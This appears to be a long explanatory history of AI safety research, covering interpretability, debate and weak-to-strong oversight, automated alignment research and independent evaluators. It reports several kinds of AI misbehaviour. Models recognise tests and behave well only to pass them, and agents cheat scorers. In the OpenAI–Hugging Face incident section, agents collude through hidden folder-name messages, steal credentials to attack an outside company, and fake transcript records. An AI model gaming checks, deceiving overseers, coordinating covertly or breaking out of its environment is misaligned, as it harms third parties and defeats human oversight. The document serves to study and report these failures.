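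### From features to steps

In March 2025 Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for showing how a model gets from a question to an answer, which a list of features doesn't show. The researchers applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute for part of the model out of 30 million features that were easier to interpret, then drew a graph of which features influenced which others on a single prompt.

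The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, features for Texas became active first and then led to the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento, so it was working in two steps. They also found that when Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, it represented possible rhymes before it began the second line. But they estimated that the method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

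### The field spreads

Neel Nanda worked under Olah at Anthropic and co-wrote its early transformer papers. He then moved to Google DeepMind, where he was leading the mechanistic interpretability team in December 2025. (Mechanistic interpretability is Olah's name for trying to reverse-engineer a network.) DeepMind already had people in the field, including Tom McGrath, who had started its first interpretability team. In 2024, McGrath helped found Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic.

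OpenAI's group also continued after Olah left. Jeffrey Wu, who had worked on RLHF, was an author of the group's GPT-4 paper, as were Leike and Sutskever, who had both resigned by the time it came out. In June 2025 OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o to study why training a model on bad answers in one narrow subject can make it behave badly in others. They traced much of the effect to features for an unpleasant persona.

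*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has an author list that fairly represents the field by then. The list includes people from Anthropic, DeepMind, Harvard, MIT, Northeastern, two London universities, several non-profits and MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers. Wu is listed at Anthropic, and Chughtai, who was later at DeepMind, is listed at Apollo Research.

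Author lists also roughly indicate each group's size, though they leave out staff who worked on other things. Google DeepMind's *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates* lists seven authors for the team's first report. Anthropic's main paper of July 2026 had 16 authors. Even the large groups are therefore small compared with companies that have thousands of employees.

### DeepMind tests the method

DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and in March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported on whether the autoencoders had practical uses. They tested how well the autoencoders could help recognise when a user wants help with something harmful, and compared them with a linear probe. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that multiplies each number in the model's activity by a learned weight and adds up the results.

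The team had reason to expect the autoencoder to do better. A probe can use every number available, so it may pick up accidental quirks of its training examples. A classifier limited to a few meaningful features should be less prone to this and cope better with unfamiliar requests. The researchers trained both kinds on 4,046 examples from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, some of them containing jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to trick a model into complying. They then tested both on 3,850 other examples with jailbreaks that neither had seen.

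The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A classifier using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar kinds of request but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed about half the gap with the linear probe. A linear probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activations than on the originals, so the autoencoder was probably discarding information that mattered.

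One result did favour the autoencoders, which helped the team notice that harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. Fixing this may have helped the linear probe, which could otherwise have learned the formatting instead of the harm, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could spot such flaws about as well. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they described being repeatedly "initially tricked by promising results", with the advantage disappearing once they tried harder to find a good simple alternative.

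*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, later tested whether autoencoders find the true features in data, a question the loss formula leaves open. It used artificial data with features the researchers had built into it. Three of the four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7 to 9% of the true features. An autoencoder can evidently reconstruct a network's activity quite well from the wrong features. Real networks may differ from artificial data, but Anthropic's talk of an engineering challenge in early 2024 now looks premature.

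### Giving up on complete understanding

Smith and colleagues moved most of their effort away from autoencoders, though they still used them to explore puzzling behaviour. In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team went further, announcing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Instead, it would choose problems that mattered for safety, try the simplest method first and measure success on a concrete task. The team still considered complete reverse-engineering one reasonable bet among several. Wiblin had already reported that Nanda thought the most ambitious version of the field was "probably dead".

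The team's main example came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found a rate of 0%. The model had become good at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team calculated the difference between the model's activity on two contrasting prompts to get a direction for "this is a test", then subtracted that direction while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Autoencoder features had done no better than this one pair of prompts. Anthropic learned that one of its safety tests had stopped working, and nobody had to understand Sonnet 4.5 in any depth to find this out, which makes it a good example of the least ambitious kind of success Olah had described in 2021.

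Commenters on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected from opposite sides. One thought that asking every project for a route to impact within ten years would put people off fundamental science, and doubted that Newton or Darwin could have given one. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes in small steps. A third, who had left interpretability off his own list of safety problems years earlier, thought the outcome had been foreseeable and blamed a "genius worship culture" around Olah.

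That last complaint has some merit. The field grew out of one person's programme, and it put a great deal of work into one method before anyone compared it carefully with simple alternatives. But researchers from the same field made those comparisons. Nanda, a former colleague of Olah's, co-wrote both critical studies of 2025.

The blogger Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, called the new position an unstable compromise and said researchers should "either commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric". The Sonnet 4.5 case counts against this, since a crude, partial understanding was enough to repair the test.

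### What Claude is ready to say

Anthropic kept working on autoencoders after DeepMind moved away from them. In June 2026, its *Circuits Updates* (2026) included new autoencoder work from its fellowship programme. But the team's most discussed result that year came from a different tool. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) described a way to list the words that a model is ready to output but hasn't. According to seminar slides by Liang (2026), the paper's authors included Subhash Kantamneni, who had led one of the critical studies the year before, but not Olah.

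For each word or word fragment it reads, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, h, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, multiplying h by a fixed table W_U gives a score for every word the model knows. In the middle layers the numbers are in a different form and the table gives poor results. The researchers therefore measured how a small change in h at a middle layer ℓ and position t alters the numbers in the final layer, at that position and at all later positions t′. They averaged the answer over 1,000 texts:

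J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The average matters because a single text would mix up what the model is generally ready to output with what it is outputting in that text. The researchers called this tool the Jacobian lens and named the patterns it picks out the J-space.

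The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". In another test, Claude thought of a sport and was about to answer soccer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, Claude answered rugby.

Next they split the model's representation of various concepts into the part inside the J-space, which made up only 6 to 7% of the variance (a measure of how much the activity differs between concepts), and the rest. Swapping only the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. According to Anthropic's summary, when the researchers stopped Claude from using its J-space, it still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts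 but lost its more complex reasoning.

This resembles a neuroscience theory in which the brain does most of its work unconsciously and broadcasts a little selected information through a "global workspace" for reasoning and speech. Gurnee and colleagues claimed only a partial likeness, because the brain's workspace relies on signals that loop back, while Claude's works in a single pass through the layers. They took no position on whether Claude has experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduced a small example on an open model, concluded that the result doesn't settle that question.

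Anthropic asked outside experts for comments, including two of the theory's developers, Dehaene and Naccache. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they describe several rounds of discussion with Lindsey in May and June. The Anthropic team changed its report during these discussions, partly in response to their questions, so they were more like reviewers of the work than detached judges.

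The lens can help safety researchers notice what a model leaves out of its written reasoning. During some alignment tests it showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing those patterns could reveal harmful behaviour that the model had otherwise concealed. In a model that the researchers had trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". The absence of alarming words is much weaker evidence than their presence, because the lens detects only concepts that the model can express as a single word or fragment, and the J-space never accounts for more than a tenth of the variance in the model's activity.

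The researchers also used the finding to change a model's behaviour. They trained it to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. They didn't train its behaviour directly, but it behaved better even when nobody interrupted. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space, and removing them undid most of the improvement.

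## What became of the plan to use AI to help people supervise AI?

While interpretability researchers look inside a model for signs of trouble, others from the early agendas worked on how to judge a model's output when nobody can check it unaided. RLHF depends on a person being able to tell which of two answers is better. If neither the rater nor any available expert can tell which of a model's two plans for securing a large computer network is safer, the rater will pick the one that looks better. Training on those choices teaches the model to write plans that look good.

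In 2018 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published three proposals for using AI to help people supervise AI. In debate, two systems argue in front of a human judge. In amplification, a person divides a question among copies of one system. In recursive reward modelling, people train an assistant on work they can judge, then use it to help them judge harder work. Geoffrey Irving, who led the debate proposal, and Jan Leike, who led the one on reward modelling, kept working on these ideas as they moved between employers.

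### Alaska or Bali?

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a game for two AI agents. Both see the same question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements. A person reads the exchange and decides which agent said the most useful true things, and that agent wins. The debates are needed only for training, and afterwards an agent can just give its answer.

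Suppose the question is where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The judge had forgotten about the passport and now leans towards Alaska. Bob answers that express passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, she resigns and Bali wins. She can't switch to Hawaii, because that would concede that Bali beats Alaska.

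The judge might have felt sure of the wrong answer halfway through the debate, but never had to compare beaches, temperatures and air fares, because the debaters chose what to argue about. If both debaters are skilled, each picks the strongest objection available, so one short exchange can replace a huge number of arguments that nobody had time to read. Similarly, a novice who can't evaluate a single move in Go can watch two experts finish a game and count the score.

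Debate depends on the paper's central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and his co-authors supported it with an analogy from the theory of computation. If both sides debate perfectly, a judge who can check only short calculations can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computer would take. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million. The judge can't count them all, but Alice must also say how many there are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob picks that half, and Alice splits it again. After about 20 rounds they are arguing over whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

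Language models could not yet hold a debate, so "AI Safety via Debate" tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each picture. With six pixels chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time, and with four, 48.2%. In the debate version, two players saw the whole picture, and one named the true digit and the other a false one. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge, which then chose the more likely of the two digits. The judge was right 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

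Part of that gain came from the judge having to choose between only two digits instead of ten. In a harder version, the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance and won whenever the judge guessed wrong. Accuracy was then 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four, still better than with random pixels. The players could not lie about the pixels themselves. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an honest player has an advantage when the judge can trust every piece of evidence, but it provides little evidence about debates in which a player can mislead the judge with words.

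People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Irving and colleagues worried about this, and didn't know whether human judges were good enough for debate to work. They suggested using several judges, training them, or finding out which questions people judge badly. The objection has lasted, as the titles of *Confirmation bias* (2025) and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) show.

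### Dividing the work

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) builds on the observation that a person with several assistants can answer harder questions than any of them could alone. Amplification uses this to train an AI system. A person breaks a question into smaller ones, sends those to copies of the current system and combines the replies. The system then learns to produce the team's answer by itself, in one step. At first the system answers randomly and the person does all the work, but each round of training improves the assistants and therefore the team.

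One of the paper's test tasks amounts to working out where a card will be after someone has repeated the same shuffle of 64 cards up to 64 times. A person could ask one copy of the system where the card will be after 32 shuffles, then ask another where a card starting from that position will be after 32 more. Once the system can handle 32 shuffles, it can therefore learn to handle 64.

On five tasks of this sort, amplification learned almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers, but used about twice as much computing per question. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split up a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But in these experiments a short program took the place of a person. The authors said the results gave no evidence about whether people can divide up real problems, the assumption that most needed testing.

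In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind built on the reward model from RLHF. They assumed that a system can learn what people want accurately enough, and that for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. They noted that the second assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer is as hard as giving one, but thought it would hold if the system also had to explain its answer.

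In recursive reward modelling, people evaluate results that are too hard to judge alone with help from an assistant they trained earlier by the same method. For example, people may be unable to tell whether a long program is secure but still able to judge whether a reported flaw is real, so they train one agent to find flaws. That agent helps them train a second agent to write secure programs, and the second can help them train a third. Leike and colleagues stressed that they were offering research questions, not a plan that was certain to work.

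### Debate goes to London

Irving kept working on debate after he left OpenAI for DeepMind. The 2018 version had a practical flaw, because winning might require an honest debater to carry out a calculation whose length grows exponentially with the size of the problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, November 2023) described new rules under which the honest side can always win with a manageable amount of work, even against a liar who does exponentially more. The new rules also cover AI systems that behave partly at random. The same three researchers published another version in 2025, which *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) cites.

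These are mathematical results about ideal players. In July 2024, a DeepMind team that included Jonah Brown-Cohen and Rohin Shah, but not Irving, tested debate with language models. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used stronger models as the debaters and a weaker model in place of the human judge. Earlier tests had used one reading task in which the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. The new tests added mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images.

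The team compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions. When the consultant was randomly assigned an answer to argue for, debate led to better judgements on every kind of task. This is a fairly weak test, because about half the time the consultant's judge hears only the case for the wrong answer. Comparing debate with letting the judge answer alone is a harder test. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), in a brief review of the field, credits the DeepMind study with identifying both conditions in which weak models can judge strong ones and conditions in which they fail to.

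Irving later moved to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, where he was still working in May 2026. The institute had also taken up research on debate. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl (2025) and institute colleagues set out what a company would have to show before it could trust a debate-trained AI to do its research without sabotaging it. The company would have to show that the AI had become good at debate, that being good at debate meant being mostly honest, that the AI would stay honest while in use, and that the setting could tolerate a few errors. The paper listed research problems that would have to be solved before the argument became convincing, so seven years after the original debate paper, the method was still a proposal.

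### Critiques, a constitution and a weak teacher

Leike's idea was applied to working language models sooner, by the OpenAI team he had taken over from Christiano. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh, Jeffrey Wu, Long Ouyang, Leike and others trained models to point out flaws in answers to questions about a passage.

In one example, the passage describes a quiet king who never gives orders, and the answer says the story takes place in a medieval kingdom. The critique points out that the setting is a video game, since the narrator ends by thanking "Minecraft Steve". Raters who saw such critiques found about 50% more flaws than raters who worked alone. They also found the planted flaw 50% more often in answers that people had written to mislead.

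Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even though their own answers were harder to fault. The researchers also tested whether models could detect flawed answers without being able to describe the flaws. They found no clear sign that this gap between detection and description closed as models grew, so a large model's critiques may leave out problems that it can detect. The raters could have found every flaw by reading the passage carefully. The experiment therefore shows that critiques save people effort and catch oversights, but not that they let people judge something beyond their understanding.

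Anthropic was working on the same problem, and all seven of its founders co-wrote *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022). In the study, people could consult an unreliable chatbot while answering difficult questions. They did substantially better than the chatbot alone and better than they did without it. The researchers called this method a trivial starting point, and they mainly wanted to know whether anyone could study scalable oversight on the models of the time.

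*Constitutional AI* (2022), another Anthropic paper, went further by doing without human labels for harm, which Anthropic's earlier RLHF training had used. The researchers wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution", and an AI system gave feedback based on those principles in place of contractors' judgements. They reported that the resulting assistant was relatively harmless and explained its objections instead of dodging the question. They could also make changes faster, by revising the principles without collecting new labels, and outsiders could in theory read what the model was supposed to do.

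Constitutional AI makes supervision cheaper, but the supervising model still has to recognise harm when it sees it. Leike's Superalignment team at OpenAI asked what happens when the supervisor is simply not good enough. Its *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) used a weak model in place of human supervisors and a strong model in place of a future system that outclasses them. The weak model labels examples, with many mistakes, and the strong model trains on the labels. The hope is that the strong model works out what the teacher was trying to say and doesn't copy its errors. The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

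PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is what the student would score if trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 70% after learning from the teacher has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5.

### Handing the research to Claude

This line of work continued at Anthropic after Leike moved there. By 2026 Jan Hendrik Kirchner, one of his 2023 co-authors, was also at Anthropic. That April, both were co-authors of *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in which AI agents looked for better ways for a weak model to teach a strong one. Two people first spent seven days tuning four existing methods. Their best result on a task of predicting which chatbot replies people prefer was a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel,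 sharing findings on a forum, and reached 0.97 in five days at a cost of about $18,000.

That number should be read with caution because the agents could submit as many attempts as they liked to the program that scored them, and they sometimes cheated. On mathematics problems, one agent found that the most common answer was usually correct and told the student to choose it, which bypassed the teacher. On coding problems, another ran the code to see whether it worked. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, and ran the main contest on chat data because it was harder to cheat on.

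The more important test was whether the methods worked elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The runner-up recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's real training system. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, whereas Wen and colleagues call it one of the best and report that it recovered 0.78 of the gap in the original setting. On Sonnet 4 it produced no statistically significant improvement. The team suspected they had set up the trial poorly, so it isn't strong evidence against the approach, but the 0.97 result has not yet led to a better product.

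In August 2026 a second study gave the agents more practical work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers already know how to measure:

- flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes (sycophancy)
- giving in to jailbreaks
- obeying instructions hidden in documents (prompt injection)
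- seeking power
- deception
- making up facts
- social bias
- violating privacy
- reward hacking
- hiding uncertainty

For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a small open model. Each attempt got about half an hour of training on one processor. The agents could not use a stronger model to generate the training data, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the small model's general ability.

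Each test measured how much of the distance to perfect behaviour a method covered, and the method's score was the geometric mean of its results on three to five tests. A geometric mean discourages methods that do well on some tests and badly on others. A method that covers 80% of the distance on one test and 5% on another has an ordinary average of 42.5% but a geometric mean of only 20%.

The best methods covered between 26% and 96% of the distance, depending on the failure. They also improved behaviour on a test the agents had not been told about and in models up to 4.7 times larger. Automated audits with Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, showed improvement in almost every case.

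The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But each person had at most eight hours and could not test an idea and improve it based on the result. The agents' winning score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it somewhat. Anthropic's example is deception, where the agents covered 85% of the distance and the human researchers 20%. The 20% is an average over six human proposals, and the company also says the best automated method was only 20% ahead of the best human one. Chen and colleagues more modestly suggest a division of labour in which people choose what to measure, agents search for methods, and people refine those methods.

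The last experiment came closest to what was proposed in 2018, because a weaker model worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. It wrote about 2,400 training examples and covered 65% of the distance on audits of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had all its training. However, Sonnet 5 was working directly towards those audits, while Anthropic has to train a commercial model for many things the audits don't measure.

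The agents tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a luckier score. The researchers found no winning method that relied on cheating. The monitor was a copy of Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it might share their blind spots. Anthropic's blog gives the study a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The other title, which includes the term "well-characterized", is more accurate because the agents had a score to improve at every step.

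### The work nobody can score

Irving and three AISI colleagues had explained in May why that qualification matters, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). They distinguish crisp tasks, where people can verify success, from fuzzy ones, where experts may disagree. Deciding whether a new AI is safe to release is a fuzzy task, and human judgement about it may be wrong in consistent ways. An AI that learns from those judgements will make the mistakes that people are least likely to notice. This could happen even if the AI has no hidden goal and is trying to help.

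An agent may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't, such as saving a test for scheming under the filename scheming_test.py, which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Some errors are already common. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on coding tasks with no solution.

Combining evidence from many studies is also difficult. Suppose ten studies all find that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If the studies all rest on the same mistaken assumption, the chance could be as high as 10%. AI systems that do research and share a design and training data are likely to share assumptions too, and they can produce far more studies than people have time to read.

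The authors doubt that debate, amplification or recursive reward modelling can yet deal with this. All three divide a judgement into parts, but some of the parts will still be fuzzy. Debate works best on a chain of logic, where one broken link settles the matter, as it did with the prime numbers. A safety assessment weighs many uncertain and related findings, and nobody has good rules for combining them. In 2018 Irving and his co-authors had already warned that debate would have difficulty with arguments built from many weak pieces of evidence. Eight years later, one of the method's inventors still regards this as an open problem.

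Simple forms of AI assistance are now common. In the August study alone, models graded answers, carried out audits, approved code and checked for cheating. Bowkis and colleagues think that training on human feedback or AI self-critique probably explains why current models write well. Debate, amplification, weak-to-strong training and the full recursive version of reward modelling are still experimental.

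Proponents and sceptics agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Wen and colleagues claim only that automated research is practical where people can score the outcome, and they expect the hard part to become designing good tests. Leike was among those who reviewed the AISI paper before publication. The two sides disagree about whether success on tasks that are easy to score will help with tasks that are not. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could train AI researchers to do work that is harder to verify. The AISI paper replies that there is no way to measure whether a skill has carried over to a task that people can't evaluate.

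The evidence so far favours the sceptics on this point, because some of the April methods transferred poorly even between crisp tasks. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing the question on problems that experts can check but other people can't. A non-expert would judge the work with an AI's help, and an expert would then check the judgement.

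## What did these researchers build outside the companies?

Irving works on these problems as chief scientist of a UK institute. Several other people from the early agendas founded or joined organisations that don't sell AI, and most of those organisations now spend at least some of their time examining the companies' models.

### Theory, and a team that ran tests

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021, after he left OpenAI. LessWrong's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* lists a small early staff of three researchers, including Christiano, and one operations person. The team wanted an alignment strategy that companies could adopt straight away and that would keep working as models grew.

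The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says it now does theoretical research on "formal mechanistic explanations" of what neural networks do. In most interpretability work, a person looks at an explanation and decides whether it is convincing. ARC wants explanations precise enough to calculate with, so that nobody has to make that judgement.

ARC's other early project, an evaluation team, was much more practical. Beth Barnes started it in 2022 after leaving OpenAI, where she had helped to hire raters for the summarisation project. The team designed tests of dangerous capabilities, which measure whether a model can do something harmful, even if it normally wouldn't. The evaluators pick a task that would be worrying if a model could finish it, give the model suitable tools and see how far it gets. In August 2023 the team published tests of whether agents built from language models could carry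 out realistic tasks on their own. The team separated from ARC that December and became METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which Barnes still led in September 2026.

Members of the same group of authors co-founded two other Berkeley non-profits. Buck Shlegeris, who wrote the 2018 amplification paper with Christiano and Amodei, co-founded Redwood Research. Its later research is mostly about how developers can get useful work from AI systems they don't fully trust. Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, became a professor at UC Berkeley, where his group helped write MMLU, a set of exam questions that became a standard measure of what language models know. In 2024 he co-founded Transluce, which builds public tools for studying AI systems, including one for searching long records of what AI agents have done.

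### Two government institutes

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). It tests leading models, often before release, and does its own research. Irving links it directly to the 2018 debate proposal, but some of its managers come from elsewhere. In October 2025 it hired Adam Beaumont, a former head of AI at the intelligence agency GCHQ, as interim director, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*.

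The US institute has changed more. It is part of NIST, the federal standards agency, and Christiano became its head of AI safety in 2024. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Christiano's home page describes him as the institute's former technical lead and current technical adviser, and as executive director of ARC. The page is undated, and he may have taken on something else since. In September 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR linked to a personal statement by Christiano whose title suggests it is about joining something.

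The British institute kept a researcher from the early agendas in its top scientific post, while the American one kept Christiano only as an adviser. Neither institute has depended on AI companies for its budget, but both have relied largely on the companies' permission to test unreleased models.

### From testing models to checking companies

METR began testing models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release, and the companies described the results in the safety documents they published with each model. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3 this way. Large companies also test their own models, but outsiders have less reason to want a particular result, and in 2022 few people anywhere had experience with this kind of testing. Company frameworks that tied safeguards to measured abilities created regular demand for such tests.

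METR does not charge for the work. According to METR's *Featured Research*, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give it free access to their models. Donations cover its other costs.

The work has gradually moved from testing models to checking what their developers claim about them. In October 2025 METR reviewed an Anthropic report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the agents they used internally, some of which were more capable than anything on sale. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any person knowing or approving. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal one.

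### Six days at OpenAI

That conclusion was about what agents might do. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They had been working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards.

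On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate seven questions about the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood on contract, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in unusual detail what they received. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. They also talked in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers and used about $400,000 of free credit on OpenAI's models.

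OpenAI first gave METR's investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI ran a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board and gave them 1,196 transcripts. Without two extra visits, METR would have had only a sample chosen by OpenAI to describe. The investigators then picked 100 random messages and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, though most of the transcripts were missing parts.

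The trouble started with faulty tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and many tried the shared store from which all the agents downloaded software. The store kept a record of what other agents had requested. On 8 July one agent began to leave messages there by creating folders whose names were the messages. More than 50 other agents found the messages within a few hours, and about 1,200 eventually took part.

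Within hours the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so any of them could have submitted a correct one. But the benchmark's published paper led them to expect that the scoring program would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. They spent much of their effort after that trying to get around the check. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others.

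The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. The agents hoped that records stored there would show how the scoring worked. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and the next day it found a way to extract data by uploading a malicious dataset. By that afternoon another agent could run its own code on the company's servers, and about 700 agents were taking part. Of 533 agents that had already been using the board for some hours, over 90% joined in, although they acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were trying to defeat.

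METR provided an independent account of the agents' motive, from three outsiders who had read the agents' reasoning. OpenAI could not have provided this itself, because a company has obvious reasons to play down such an incident. It was much less clear what the incident implied about OpenAI, because the agreement ruled out most of the relevant questions. The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate, or what the agents did after 13 July, when they went on compromising OpenAI's own systems. METR had recently argued for broader investigations that would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs. The Decoder reported that such investigations could take weeks or months.

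METR could not check everything, even within the agreed scope. OpenAI had shut down and encrypted the main model, so nobody could question it or rerun its tasks. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained fakes, in which the record showed one command but the agent had run another. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests of the trick, and it might have missed more skilful ones.

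The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the attackers. These copies wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch. The copies also tended to side with whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that Sol had lied in its analysis, but said it might not have noticed. As evaluators take on larger investigations, they will depend more on the kind of system they are investigating.

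OpenAI could remove confidential information before publication. It limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and cut some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR said the cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions except what the report pointed out. In a footnote, METR admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. It said this worry had affected some decisions about drafting and redactions, but that it stood by its findings.

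### Changing sides

Much of METR's staff comes from the companies it examines, and more people made that move in 2026. Joe Benton, who had managed Anthropic's scalable oversight team according to The Tribune's *Another AI Researcher quits, claims companies racing to build machines* (2026), left at the end of August. He announced on 11 September that he would join METR, according to Rai's *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (2026). That month, he and Josh Engels of Google DeepMind told NBC News they were joining METR. Benton thought a company could lose control of its systems without the public finding out, and pointed out that people had learned of the Hugging Face attack only because the agents reached the open internet. He wanted companies to disclose near-misses and have outsiders confirm that they met minimum standards.

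Researchers also move from outside organizations to the companies. Among those OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, Mikita Balesni had come from Apollo Research, another evaluator, and Tomek Korbak had come from AISI.

### Are the evaluators independent?

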